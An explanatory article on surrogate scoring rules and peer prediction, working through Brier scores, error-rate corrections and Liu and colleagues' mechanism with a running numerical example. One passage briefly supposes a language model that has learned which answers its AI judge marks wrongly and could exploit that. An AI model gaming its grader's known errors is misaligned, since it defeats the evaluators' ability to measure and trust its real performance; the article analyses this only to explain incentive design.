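# Surrogate Scoring Rules and Peer Prediction: Rewarding Truthful Answers When the Truth Is Noisy or Missing

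## What goes wrong when a forecast cannot be checked against the truth?

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability forecast and the outcome into a number, which might be a payment, a grade or a place in a ranking. Meteorologists developed much of the method, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts how it grew during the 1970s into a general theory with uses in economics and psychology too. The theory centres on *proper* scoring rules, under which a forecaster expects to do best by reporting what she believes. But the formula needs the outcome, so it cannot score a forecast of rain if nobody ever learns whether it rained.

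Two lines of research try to work around this problem. *Surrogate scoring rules* compare a forecast with an error-prone stand-in for the truth and correct for the stand-in's errors. *Peer prediction* scores each person's report by comparing it with other people's reports, without using the truth. Researchers in both areas study incentives, so they ask what an *agent*, which may be a person or a language model, would report if it cared only about its score. The *reference answer* is whatever the agent's report is scored against.

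### The Brier score

Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where the grading of forecasts had been a sore point for decades. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that existing grading systems tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system": it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. His remedy was to ask for probabilities and penalise the squared error. On his original scale 0 was perfect and 2 the worst possible. The version below is turned round so that higher is better:

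S(q, y) = 1 − (q − y)²

Here q is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who says 0.7 for rain scores 0.91 if it rains and 0.51 if it stays dry.

Suppose she actually believes the probability is p. Her expected score for reporting q takes two lines:

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²]
= 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on her report. It penalizes her whenever q differs from p, so honesty is her single best report. More generally, Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if no report beats the honest one in expectation, and *strictly* proper if every other report does worse.

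A sensible-looking scoring rule can easily fail. The *linear* score equals the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Someone who believes an event has a 0.7 chance of happening expects a score of 0.58 from reporting 0.7 (0.7² + 0.3²) and 0.7 from reporting certainty, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Another rule gives 1 if the outcome the forecaster called more likely occurs and 0 otherwise. This rule is proper but not strictly proper, because the same person expects the same score from reporting 0.99 as from reporting 0.7.

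If p is instead the event's real probability, which the forecaster may not know, the same algebra gives her true expected score. That score falls as the squared distance between her forecast and p grows, so a more accurate forecaster scores higher on average. An employer can therefore use average scores to identify experts, but Gneiting and Raftery warn that everyone must have forecast the same set of events, since weather is more predictable in some places than in others. In Brier's own example, ten real rain forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, where lower is better. Forecasting the observed frequency of rain every time would have scored 0.42.

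### A running example

Some numbers will help from here on. An item is good with probability 0.8 and bad with probability 0.2. The item could be a restaurant meal, a student essay or a chatbot's answer. An observer examines it and comes away with one of two impressions, "high" or "low", and the chance of each depends on what the item is really like:

| | Item is good | Item is bad |
|---|---|---|
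| Observer sees "high" | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Observer sees "low" | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Her private impression is her *signal*. The 0.8 is the *prior*, the probability that the item is good before anyone has looked. Her belief after looking is her *posterior*, which follows from Bayes' rule. She sees "high" with overall probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, and the 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 part comes from good items, so "high" raises her belief that the item is good to 0.72/0.78, or about 0.92. "Low" reduces it to 0.08/0.22, or about 0.36.

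To use her verdict as a reference answer, one needs to know two *error rates*. We write 1 for good or "high" and 0 for bad or "low". Then e+ is the chance that the verdict is 0 when the truth is 1, which here is 0.1, and e- is the chance that the verdict is 1 when the truth is 0, which here is 0.3. This observer is lenient, since she is more likely to pass a bad item than to fail a good one.

If the truth eventually comes out, examining the evidence raises a forecaster's expected score. A forecaster who never looks and always says 0.8 has an expected Brier score of 0.84. The observer, who reports 0.92 or 0.36 depending on her signal, averages about 0.89. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) proves more generally that, under any strictly proper rule, extra information never lowers the expected score of someone who uses it properly, and raises it whenever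 the information changes her forecast.

### What there is to score against

The Brier score works as it stands when the truth becomes known. For example, we can score a forecast of rain once the day has passed, and we can score a language model's stated confidence in its answer to an arithmetic problem because the grader has the answer key.

Sometimes a forecast can only be checked against a reference that is itself sometimes wrong. A home test for an infection misses some cases and flags some healthy people, at rates the manufacturer has measured. An *AI judge*, a language model that grades another model's output, is a similar reference once a developer has compared enough of its verdicts with careful human review to know how often it errs in each direction.

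Scoring forecasts against such a reference as if it were the truth can reward false reports. In the running example, suppose a second observer with the same error rates supplies the reference. If a forecaster believes that the item is good with probability p, she expects a "high" reference with probability 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p), and under the ordinary Brier score this is her best report. After seeing "low", she believes the item is good with probability 0.36, but her best report is 0.52. She therefore expects a better score for calling the item probably good, even though she thinks it is probably bad. Even a forecaster who knew the truth about each item could raise her average score from 0.86 to 0.886 by reporting 0.9 for good items and 0.3 for bad ones instead of the truth. If the error rates are known, surrogate scoring rules can remove this distortion by correcting the score.

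In the hardest situation, a report can be compared only with other people's reports. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) lists product surveys, restaurant reviews and online courses in which students mark each other's essays. An AI example would be several models reviewing a long technical report that nobody on the staff has the time or knowledge to check. Some of these cases have a true answer that is out of reach, but others may have none. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) starts from the observation that there is no public criterion for whether a subjective judgment is truthful.

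In practice, it can be hard to distinguish having a noisy reference from having none. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project that collected confidence scores for scientific claims when no one could say in advance which claims would hold up. The team wanted a surrogate for the truth with known error rates but had none, so they estimated both the surrogate and its error rates from the participants' own predictions. Without the truth, they could not claim much about whether they had found the best experts.

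When only reports are available, the obvious payment schemes have problems. Kong (2019) points out in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* that a flat fee per answer tempts people to answer many questions without trying. Shnayder and colleagues give the example of Google's 2015 Local Guides programme, which awarded points for the number of reviews and not their quality. Mixing in a few questions with known answers is sound where such questions exist, but Kong and Schoenebeck note that it is expensive, and impossible where opinions are purely personal. Paying people for agreeing with each other can reward the expected answer over the honest one.

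### Equilibrium and dominance

When reports cannot be checked against the truth, their reliability depends on the mechanism's guarantee of honest reporting. These guarantees vary in strength.

A *strategy* is an agent's rule for turning signals into reports, such as "say what I saw" or "always say high." A *Bayes-Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can raise her expected payment, given what she privately knows, by changing only her own strategy. (Shnayder and colleagues remark that "correlated equilibrium" would be more exact here, but most papers use "Bayes-Nash.") A *dominant strategy* is best for an agent whatever the others do.

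When the truth arrives, honesty is a dominant strategy under the Brier score because nobody else's report enters the formula. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), which gave peer prediction its name, treats each rater's report as an implied forecast of another rater's report and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, but it is no longer dominant. Suppose the observer in the running example learns that her colleague has stopped looking and writes "high" on every item. When she sees "low", writing "low" is a bad forecast of his report, so she earns more by writing "high".

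Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, object mainly that when honesty is only an equilibrium, an agent has reason to be honest if all the others are, but may gain by misreporting if some are not. Each agent therefore needs a belief about the others before deciding what to report. If honesty is a dominant strategy, agents don't need such beliefs.

Without the truth, a payment rule can make honesty dominant only in a weaker sense. If all the other agents' reports are noise, nothing can distinguish an honest report from a made-up one, so no payment rule can favour honesty. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2022) therefore requires that honesty never pay less than another strategy, and that it pay strictly more whenever the others' reports, taken on average, carry some information about the truth.

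They also restrict agents to *uniform strategies*, which apply the same rule to every task. This excludes a grader who reads the first ten essays carefully and writes "high" on the rest. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), the usual defence is that the designer can shuffle the tasks so that participants cannot tell them apart. That seems fair for short, similar questions, but it is less convincing for essays, because graders can still tell shuffled essays apart by features such as length.

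Dominance concerns only one agent choosing alone. Kong stresses that a mechanism can make honesty dominant and still pay the whole group more for some other joint behaviour, which agents who can talk to each other could coordinate on.

### What has to stand in for the truth

Any method that works without the truth relies on assumptions instead. Shnayder and colleagues, for example, assume that agents care about their reports only because the reports affect their payment, which excludes a reviewer who wants to send customers to a particular restaurant.

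The remaining assumptions concern information. Methods that ask a single question usually assume a *common prior*, which means that all agents start from the same beliefs about how truth and signals are distributed. In Miller and colleagues' original scheme, the designer must also know that distribution. Methods that use many questions can drop this requirement, but they assume instead that the questions are alike. In the running example, the 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3 must hold for every item, so that patterns across items can provide information that no single item does. Liu and colleagues give the example of forecasting which studies from one journal and one year will replicate. A mix of easy and hard questions would fit the assumption poorly.

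They further assume *conditional independence*, meaning that once the truth about an item is fixed, one agent's signal gives no further information about another's. Two observers may both be wrong about an item, but their errors must be independent. This is probably the assumption most likely to fail in ordinary use. Kong and Schoenebeck describe students who, instead of reading an essay closely, glance at the name on top and check the grammar. Their grades will agree, but not because of the quality of the argument. Liu and colleagues concede that if agents can coordinate on such side information, no mechanism can elicit honest predictions without access to the truth.

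The designer also needs to know whether good items outnumber bad ones, which cannot be learned from the reports alone. In a mirror image of the running example, only 20% of items are good, the error rates are swapped (e+ = 0.3, e- = 0.1), and every observer reports the opposite of what she sees. "High" still turns up on 78% of items, and any two observers agree just as often, so no number of reports could distinguish this world from the honest one. Liu and colleagues therefore require the designer to have this knowledge from another source, and they exclude an even split, where it would not help.

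## How can a score be corrected when the reference answer has known error rates?

A designer who treats the lenient observer's verdicts as the truth rewards false reports. If she knows the observer's error rates, she can adjust the score a report earns under each verdict so that the errors cancel on average.

### Deriving the payments

Write q for the forecaster's report and z for the reference answer, which is 1 for "high" and 0 for "low". The designer wants one payment, A, for a "high" verdict and another, B, for a "low" one, such that the two average out to the score the truth would have given. A good item gets a "high" verdict with probability 1 − e+ and a "low" verdict with probability e+. For a bad item the probabilities are e- and 1 − e-. So A and B must satisfy two equations:

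(1 − e+)A + e+B = S(q, 1)

e-A + (1 − e-)B = S(q, 0)

To find A, multiply the first equation by 1 − e- and the second by e+, and subtract. B drops out, and the coefficient of A is (1 − e+)(1 − e-) − e+e-, which simplifies to 1 − e+ − e-. Eliminating A instead gives B:

A = [(1 − e-)S(q, 1) − e+S(q, 0)] / (1 − e+ − e-)

B = [(1 − e+)S(q, 0) − e-S(q, 1)] / (1 − e+ − e-)

This is the surrogate scoring rule on which Liu and colleagues build their method. Substituting A and B back into the first equation confirms that it works. For a good item, the coefficients of S(q, 0) in the numerator are −(1 − e+)e+ and +e+(1 − e+), which cancel. The coefficients of S(q, 1) sum to (1 − e+)(1 − e-) − e+e-, which equals the denominator, so the average payment is S(q, 1). For a bad item, the S(q, 1) terms cancel instead, and the average payment is S(q, 0).

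Because the result holds for good and bad items separately, it holds for any mixture of them. Whatever the forecaster believes, she expects the same from A and B as from the ordinary score against the truth, so honest reporting is still best for her. The designer does not need to know what fraction of items are good.

In the running example e+ is 0.1 and e- is 0.3, so the denominator is 0.6. Against the truth, a report of 0.8 would earn a Brier score of 0.96 if the item is good and 0.36 if it is bad. The corrected payments are:

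- "High": (0.7 × 0.96 − 0.1 × 0.36) / 0.6 = 1.06
- "Low": (0.9 × 0.36 − 0.3 × 0.96) / 0.6 = 0.06

If the item is good, the forecaster averages 0.9 × 1.06 + 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.96. If it is bad, she averages 0.3 × 1.06 + 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.36. A forecaster who knows the truth about every item no longer gains by reporting 0.9 and 0.3 in place of 1 and 0, because her honest reports now average 1 and the shaded reports average 0.974.

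The formula comes from machine learning. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) studied how to train a classifier when labels have been flipped at random, with a different probability for each class. They showed that this correction, applied to a loss (a score with its sign reversed), makes the average loss on noisy labels equal the loss on clean ones. Van Rooyen and Williamson (2018) say in *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels* that the idea was already implicit in work by Kearns from 1998. Liu and colleagues applied the correction to incentives. If the corrected score has the same expectation as the true one, a self-interested forecaster has the same reasons to be honest under either. They also define surrogate scoring rules more broadly, as any score against a noisy reference whose expected value is an increasing function of the expected score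 against the truth.

The correction can push payments outside their original range, as *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) points out for losses. For example, a forecaster who reports 1 gets 1.17 for a "high" verdict and −0.5 for a "low" one. A designer who cannot fine people can add 0.5 to every payment without affecting anyone's best report. Adding a constant doesn't work for the logarithmic score, which has no lower limit because it pays the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Natarajan and colleagues state their result only for bounded losses.

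### How informative the reference has to be

The formula divides by 1 − e+ − e-, so it fails if the error rates add up to 1. Suppose a reviewer passes a random 70% of items without looking at any of them. Then e+ is 0.3 and e- is 0.7, and the reviewer is equally likely to label good and bad items "high". The two equations for A and B have identical left-hand sides but different right-hand sides, so no payments can satisfy both.

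Error rates that add up to more than 1 don't cause this problem because, as Liu and Chen observe, flipping such a signal turns it into an ordinary informative one. If the observer in the running example swapped "high" and "low", e+ would be 0.9 and e- would be 0.7. The denominator would become negative, and the formula would give the same score for her "low" as it used to give for her "high".

References that are only slightly informative are usable but expensive. The two payments differ by (S(q, 1) − S(q, 0)) / (1 − e+ − e-), so the variance of the payment for a fixed report is

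Pr[z = 1] × Pr[z = 0] × (S(q, 1) − S(q, 0))² / (1 − e+ − e-)²

For a report of 0.8 in the running example, the variance of the payment is 0.172, compared with 0.058 if the designer could see the truth. She therefore needs about three times as many items to measure the forecaster's average score equally well. With error rates of 0.4 in both directions, the payments for the same report would be 2.16 and −0.84, and she would need almost forty times as many items. The correction still guarantees the right average, but a single payment based on such a noisy reference is mostly luck. Noisy labels cause a similar problem when training classifiers. Part of the error bound that Natarajan and colleagues prove grows in proportion to 1/(1 − e+ − e−).

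### Yes-or-no answers

A gentler correction is possible if the agent only has to say "good" or "bad". Natarajan and colleagues show that noise in the reference moves the threshold at which an agent should switch answers. An agent who wants to match the lenient observer should say "good" whenever her belief that the true answer is "good" exceeds (0.5 − 0.3)/0.6, or one third, whereas the threshold for being right more often than wrong is one half.

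The designer can move the threshold back by penalising the two kinds of disagreement differently. In this example she charges 0.6 when the agent says "good" and the reference says "low", and 0.4 when the agent says "bad" and the reference says "high". (The first weight is (1 − e+ + e-)/2 and the second is whatever remains out of 1.) The average penalties are then:

| | Item is good | Item is bad |
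|---|---|---|
| Agent says "good" | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Agent says "bad" | 0.36 | 0.12 |

In both columns, the penalty for the wrong answer is 0.3 higher than the penalty for the right one. Agents who answer the same items are therefore ranked, on average, by their true error rates. No penalty exceeds 0.6.

When the reference errs equally often in both directions, the two weights are equal, and simple agreement with the reference ranks agents correctly. Scores for probability forecasts still need correcting. If both error rates are 0.1, a forecaster whose belief is 0.9 does best under the uncorrected Brier score by reporting 0.82.

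### More than two outcomes

With several possible outcomes the designer needs the whole *confusion matrix*, a table C with a row for each true outcome and a column for each reference answer. Each entry is the probability of that answer given that outcome. The pair of equations becomes

scores against the truth = C × payments

and multiplying both sides by the inverse of C gives the payments. Liu and colleagues give an example with outcomes 0, 1 and 2, in which the reference is right half the time and gives each wrong answer a quarter of the time. Every diagonal entry of the inverse is then 3 and every other entry is −1, so that when the reference says 0 the payment is

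3S(q, 0) − S(q, 1) − S(q, 2)

and similarly for the other two answers. If the truth is 0, S(q, 0) appears in the average payment with weight 0.5 × 3 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 1. The weight on S(q, 1) is −0.5 + 0.75 − 0.25 = 0, and S(q, 2) vanishes in the same way.

The requirement that the error rates not add up to 1 becomes a requirement that C have an inverse. C has no inverse if, for example, two outcomes lead to each reference answer with the same probabilities, because two of its rows are then identical. Van Rooyen and Williamson prove a more general version that lets the reference use a different set of answers from the truth, which covers labels that are sometimes missing. For example, a teacher who checks one essay in four at random, and never errs when she checks, could give four times the ordinary score on the essays she checks and zero on the rest. In machine learning, this inverse-matrix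 method is also called "backward" correction, as *Learning from Noisy Labels with No Change to the Training Process* notes.

Error rates are harder to estimate when there are more than two possible outcomes. Three outcomes involve six separate error rates, and Liu and colleagues doubt that these stay constant across questions. A label such as "good" means much the same for every item, but the third option in one multiple-choice question is unrelated to the third option in the next.

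### What wrong error rates do

A designer will rarely know the error rates exactly. Suppose she assumes a+ and a- when the real rates are e+ and e-, and let P be the probability that the forecaster assigns to a "high" verdict. Multiplying the payments by P and 1 − P and collecting terms gives an expected payment of

r S(q, 1) + (1 − r) S(q, 0), where r = (P − a-) / (1 − a+ − a-)

This is what somebody with a belief of r would expect if the truth were available. Her best report is therefore r, or the nearer end of the scale when r falls below 0 or above 1. (The same expression for recovering a clean probability from a noisy one appears in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014), where it determines how much each training example counts.)

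If the assumed rates are right, r equals the forecaster's actual belief. The table shows what happens otherwise when the real rates are e+ = 0.1 and e- = 0.3:

| Forecaster's belief | Best report, no correction | Best report, assuming 0.1 and 0.1 | Best report, assuming 0.3 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |

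A forecaster with a belief of 0.5 expects a "high" verdict with probability 0.6, and without any correction she reports 0.6. If the designer assumes that both error rates are 0.1, the forecaster reports (0.6 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.625, which is even further from her true belief. This happens because the reference leans towards "high", while the designer's correction assumes errors that pull the verdict probabilities towards 0.5 and so pushes reports away from it. With these numbers, the bad correction does more harm than no correction for beliefs between about 0.33 and 0.85, and less harm outside that range. Overestimating the errors is riskier still. If the designer assumes 0.3 for both rates, every forecaster whose belief exceeds two thirds does best to report 1.

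Small mistakes in the assumed error rates have a limited effect on payments as long as the reference is reasonably informative. Liu and colleagues prove that if each assumed rate is within ε of the real one, no payment is off by more than 12ε × (maximum score) / (1 − e+ − e-)². The bound holds for bounded scores and for ε up to a quarter of the gap between e+ + e- and 1. It is loose, since with ε = 0.01 it allows an error of 0.33 in the running example, while raising both assumed rates by 0.01 changes the payments for a report of 0.8 by at most about 0.02. But mistakes in the rates can still distort payments much more when the reference is close to guessing, because the denominator is squared and close to zero. The designer may have measured the rates on a sample with known answers. Whether she can estimate them from the reports themselves is a separate problem.

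### Errors that the forecaster can foresee

Error rates that are right on average can still be wrong for the items a particular forecaster sees. Suppose the reference rates 30% of bad items "high" overall, but 80% of the bad items that look polished. A forecaster who recognises an item as both polished and bad expects a "high" verdict with probability 0.8. Her best report is then (0.8 − 0.3)/0.6, or about 0.83, even though she knows the item is bad.

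The proof above assumes conditional independence, which rules this case out. Whatever the forecaster has seen, e+ and e- must still be the chances of a wrong verdict when she works out what A and B are worth to her. The reference may err more on some items than on others, as long as her information does not tell her which ones. A language model that has learned which answers its AI judge marks incorrectly would violate the condition in the same way as the forecaster in this case.

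The condition also matters when nobody is being strategic. A forecaster who makes the same mistakes as the reference, reporting 1 whenever the reference is "high" and 0 whenever it is "low", scores 1.17 on 78% of items and 1.5 on the other 22%, for an average of 1.24. A forecaster who is always right averages only 1. The corrected score can therefore reward shared errors more than accuracy. If a forecaster's average corrected score over many items exceeds the original score's maximum, the designer should suspect shared errors.

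Conditional independence can hold even without an objective truth. Liu and colleagues give the example of asking how likely it is that an essay is well written. There may be no objectively correct answer, but their method still applies if a single underlying quality accounts for all the agreement between readers.

### Stand-ins that are right on average

The designer needs no error rates if the stand-in for the truth is unbiased. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) considers questions that take too long to resolve, such as whether humans will have travelled to Mars by 2030. Its rule pays 1 − (q − t)² for a forecast q, where the proxy t is itself a probability between 0 and 1. If the proxy is unbiased, meaning that its average is the event's real probability p, the expected payment is 1 − (variance of t) − (q − p)². Only the last term depends on the forecast,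 so honesty is best even if the proxy is not exactly right on any question. The paper proves that this rule is strictly proper if and only if the proxy is unbiased.

An uncorrected "high" or "low" fails the test because the lenient observer's verdicts average 0.3 + 0.6p rather than p. Recoding "high" as 7/6 and "low" as −1/2 makes the average p. Scoring forecasts against these values gives the surrogate payments, apart from an amount that depends on the verdict but not on the report. This fits Liu and colleagues' description of their rules as a particular class of proxy scoring rules. The recoded values lie outside the range from 0 to 1, but no recoding within that range would be unbiased, because the proxy would have to average 1 for an event that is certain to happen, and it could only do so by always being 1.

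Sometimes the way a check is collected makes it unbiased. In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) study students who mark their own home exams and may have to take a retest. The retest score is noisy, but on average it equals the student's real competence on a scale from 0 to 1. In one of their schemes, a student who reports r faces a retest with probability r. She gets r + 1/4 if there is no retest and 2s − 3/4 if she scores s in one. Her expected grade is 1/4 + 2rc − r², where c is her competence, and this is highest when r = c. A student with a competence of 0.8 expects 0.89 if she reports honestly and 0.85 if she claims a perfect score. The scheme inflates some grades, by up to a quarter of the scale for the weakest students.

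World events can't be retested, so Witkowski and colleagues built a proxy from the forecasts themselves. They took the average forecast m on each question and moved it away from 0.5 with the formula m²/(m² + (1 − m)²), which turns 0.7 into 0.84. They did this because forecasters hold different evidence. When several forecasters independently lean the same way, their combined evidence is stronger than the average forecast suggests.

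Witkowski and colleagues tested the proxy on the third year of the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament for the US intelligence community. They compared 210 pairs of forecasters with at least 60 questions in common. Scoring 30 questions against real outcomes identified the better forecaster in a pair with an estimated probability of 0.82, compared with 0.73 for scoring against the proxy. With four questions or fewer, the proxy was slightly more accurate, presumably because it is less noisy than a single outcome. As the number of questions grew, its accuracy seemed to level off below that of real outcomes, which suggests that some bias remained. The test covered only the measurement of accuracy. Witkowski and colleagues acknowledge that dishonest equilibria can arise, as in peer prediction, when the forecasts that make up the proxy also determine the forecasters' pay.

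## Can the error rates be learned from the reports alone?

The corrected score needs error rates, and measuring them normally takes a sample of items with known answers. Liu and colleagues found a way to get both the reference answer and its error rates from the agents' reports, without such a sample. Witkowski and colleagues also built their proxy from other people's forecasts, but they relied on it being roughly unbiased. Liu and colleagues assume that their reference is biased and estimate by how much.

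The method works because people's error rates affect how often they agree. Two careful observers agree on an item much more often than two who are guessing, so given enough items, the method can estimate the error rates from the pattern of agreement.

### From forecasts to a reference answer

The mechanism has five steps:

1. The designer gives each item to at least three randomly chosen agents and collects a forecast from each.
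2. She turns every forecast into a 0 or a 1 with a weighted coin. A forecast of 0.7 becomes 1 with probability 0.7.
3. To score an agent on an item, she picks one of the other agents who forecast it and uses that person's 0 or 1 as the reference answer.
4. She estimates the error rates of such references from the other agents' draws on all the items.
5. She puts the agent's forecast, the reference and the estimated rates into the corrected score, and pays the result.

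An agent's own forecasts affect neither her reference answer nor its estimated error rates, so she cannot raise her pay by tampering with either.

The fourth step is the new one. Let u be the chance that a draw is 1 when the item is good (this is 1 − e+), let v be the chance that it is 1 when the item is bad (this is e-), and let p be the fraction of items that are good. The designer knows none of these. She can, however, count how often one draw is 1, how often two agents' draws on the same item are both 1, and how often three agents' draws are all 1. Call these frequencies f1, f2 and f3. Under conditional independence, the chances multiply once the item's quality is fixed:

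f1 = pu + (1 − p)v

f2 = pu² + (1 − p)v²

f3 = pu³ + (1 − p)v³

That makes three equations for three unknowns. To solve them, write a for the sum u + v and b for the product uv. Both u and v then satisfy x² = ax − b. Averaging this equation over good and bad items gives f2 = a·f1 − b, and multiplying it by x before averaging gives f3 = a·f2 − b·f1. Solving these two for a and b gives:

a = (f3 − f1·f2) / (f2 − f1²)

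b = (f1·f3 − f2²) / (f2 − f1²)

Suppose the agents in the running example simply report their verdicts. This amounts to forecasting 1 or 0, so the coin makes no difference. One verdict is "high" on 78% of items. Two are both "high" with frequency 0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.666, and three with frequency 0.8 × 0.9³ + 0.2 × 0.3³ = 0.5886. The formulas give:

- Sum: (0.5886 − 0.78 × 0.666) / (0.666 − 0.78²) = 0.06912 / 0.0576 = 1.2
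- Product: (0.78 × 0.5886 − 0.666²) / 0.0576 = 0.27

The two numbers with this sum and product are 0.9 and 0.3. The observers pass 90% of good items and 30% of bad ones, so e+ is 0.1 and e- is 0.3. The first equation then gives p = (0.78 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 0.8, so the designer has recovered e+, e- and p without seeing any true answers.

Pairs of reports would not have been enough to learn the error rates. If 60% of items were good, and observers passed 97.6% of the good ones and 48.6% of the bad ones, f1 and f2 would be the same to three decimal places. Only f3 would differ, at 0.604 instead of 0.589.

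A fourth report per item adds no information about the rates. Liu and colleagues prove that all the higher frequencies follow from the first three, and the same algebra gives f4 = a·f3 − b·f2. A designer with four reports per item can still use this equation to check her assumptions. In the running example, all four verdicts should be "high" on 52.65% of items. If the figure is clearly different over many items, one of her assumptions is wrong.

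The coin in step 2 adds noise when agents report probabilities. Honest observers in the running example forecast 0.92 or 0.36, and the resulting draws are 1 for 87% of good items and 53% of bad ones. The gap between good and bad items shrinks from 0.6 to 0.34, and the variance of the payment for a fixed report roughly triples. Rounding each forecast to 0 or 1 would recover the original verdicts here. But if bad items were rarer, both forecasts could be above one half, and rounding would make every reference 1.

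### The mirror solution

The formulas give 0.9 and 0.3 but do not determine which number belongs to the good items. The designer could equally well assign 0.3 to the good items and 0.9 to the bad ones. Then e+ is 0.7, e- is 0.9 and p is 0.2, which is the mirror-image world described earlier. This swap only exchanges the two terms in each equation, so f1, f2, f3 and every frequency involving more reports stay the same.

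A designer who knows that most items are good can rule out p = 0.2. If she is wrong, she corrects with the mirror error rates, and each forecaster's best report becomes 1 minus their belief, so someone who is 92% sure that an item is good does best to report 0.08. This reversal can also happen when the split between good and bad items is close to even, because sampling error may push the estimate of p across one half.

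For evenly split sets, Liu and Chen suggest adding items whose answers the designer already knows. For example, adding 25 good items to such a set of 100 raises the share of good ones to 60%.

A question with more than two possible answers has more solutions, one for every way of assigning names to the answers. With three answers there are six solutions, and the designer must know the order of the answers from most to least common to choose among them. She must also estimate eight unknowns, compared with three when there are two answers. Some other mechanisms don't need this outside knowledge, but under them a group that consistently swaps the names of the answers can earn as much as an honest group.

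### The guarantee

Liu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited items and agents, the mechanism makes honesty an agent's best uniform strategy whatever uniform strategies the others use. They call this *dominant uniform strategy truthfulness*. Honesty is strictly best if the others' average forecast differs between good and bad items, because a forecast's expected payment then equals its expected score against the truth. Otherwise, the error rates add up to 1 and the designer pays nothing.

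Honest reporting is still an agent's best strategy when others are dishonest, because their dishonesty only changes the error rates, which the designer measures. Suppose half of the agents stop looking and write "high" on everything. A randomly chosen reference report is now "high" for 95% of good items and 65% of bad ones, so the formulas give e+ = 0.05 and e- = 0.65, and the corrected score uses those rates. An observer who sees "low" still does best by reporting 0.36, whereas Miller and colleagues' scheme could reward her for writing "high". She does best by being honest even if all the others report the opposite of what they see. A designer who knows that most items are good would then estimate e+ = 0.9 and e- = 0.7, and correct for the reversal.

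The proof assumes, as before, that the items are independent and alike, and that agents' errors are independent once the truth is fixed. Conditional independence matters even more here than when the designer knows the error rates, because she now uses it to estimate them. In an extreme case, the agents are copies of one language model and give identical verdicts on every item. Then f1, f2 and f3 are all 0.78, the sum is 1 and the product is 0, so the estimated error rates are both zero. The model still passes 30% of bad items, but the designer can't tell this from the reports, and her corrected score simply rewards agreement with the model. The check with a fourth report doesn't help either, since four copies also agree every time.

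Milder overlap causes the same problem to a lesser degree. The method can measure only the errors that agents make separately. If two graders are both impressed by neat formatting, some of their agreement is shared error, which the formulas count as accuracy.

### How much data the estimate needs

With a limited number of items, the designer must use observed frequencies in place of the true ones. Liu and colleagues show that the resulting error in the estimated rates has two parts. The first is sampling error, which shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of items. The second shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of agents. It arises because the designer never draws the same agent twice for an item, so when agents differ in skill, the second and third draws come from a slightly different group than the first.

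They also show that honesty remains exactly dominant with finite data if agents can report only certain values, such as whole percentages, and there are enough items and agents. This can require a great deal of data. Under the Brier score, somebody who believes 0.70 loses only 0.0001 on average by reporting 0.71, so estimation errors must be too small to outweigh that loss.

The formulas are sensitive to small changes in the counts. For 100 items in the running example, the expected counts, rounded to whole numbers, are 78 items where the first verdict is "high", 67 where the first two are, and 59 where all three are. From these counts the designer would estimate e+ at 0.11 and e- at 0.21, although the real e- is 0.30. If the middle count were 66 instead of 67, she would estimate them at 0.04 and 0.50. An observer who sees "low" and knows which estimates the designer is using should report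 0.46 in the first case and 0.05 in the second.

The formulas are this sensitive because they divide by f2 − f1², which is only 0.0576 here. It equals p(1 − p)(1 − e+ − e-)², so it shrinks further when one outcome is rare or the reports are only weakly informative. Collecting more than three reports per item helps because the designer can then average over many pairs and triples. To avoid enormous payments, Liu and colleagues also have the designer pay nothing when the estimate of 1 − e+ − e- is too close to zero. They leave the search for estimators that need less data to future work.

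### Testing the scores on real forecasts

Real forecasters are unlikely to satisfy the assumptions exactly. To see how much this matters, Liu and colleagues took 14 existing sets of forecasts with known outcomes, computed surrogate scores without using the outcomes, and compared them with the true scores. The data came from three projects:

| Project | Datasets | Questions in each | Forecasters in each | Majority correct |
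|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project | 4 | 94–122 | 948–3,086 | 90–96% |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 3 | 44–203 | 79–316 | 86–93% |
| MIT studies | 7 | 50–90 | 20–51 | 58–76% |

The first two projects were long-running forecasting contests. In the MIT studies, students and laboratory staff answered questions about state capitals, the prices of artworks and trivia. In four of the seven datasets, they gave only yes-or-no votes. Liu and colleagues kept only questions with two possible outcomes and people who had answered at least 15 of them. They used each person's final forecast on a question.

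They tried three scoring rules: the Brier score, the logarithmic score, and a rank-based score that measures how well a forecaster separates events that happened from events that didn't. All three were penalties in this test, so lower was better. For each rule, they grouped forecasters by true score and fitted a line through the group averages. A perfect surrogate would give a slope of 1. The slopes were 0.74 for the Brier score, 0.73 for the logarithmic score and 0.84 for the rank-based score, and all three lines passed close to zero.

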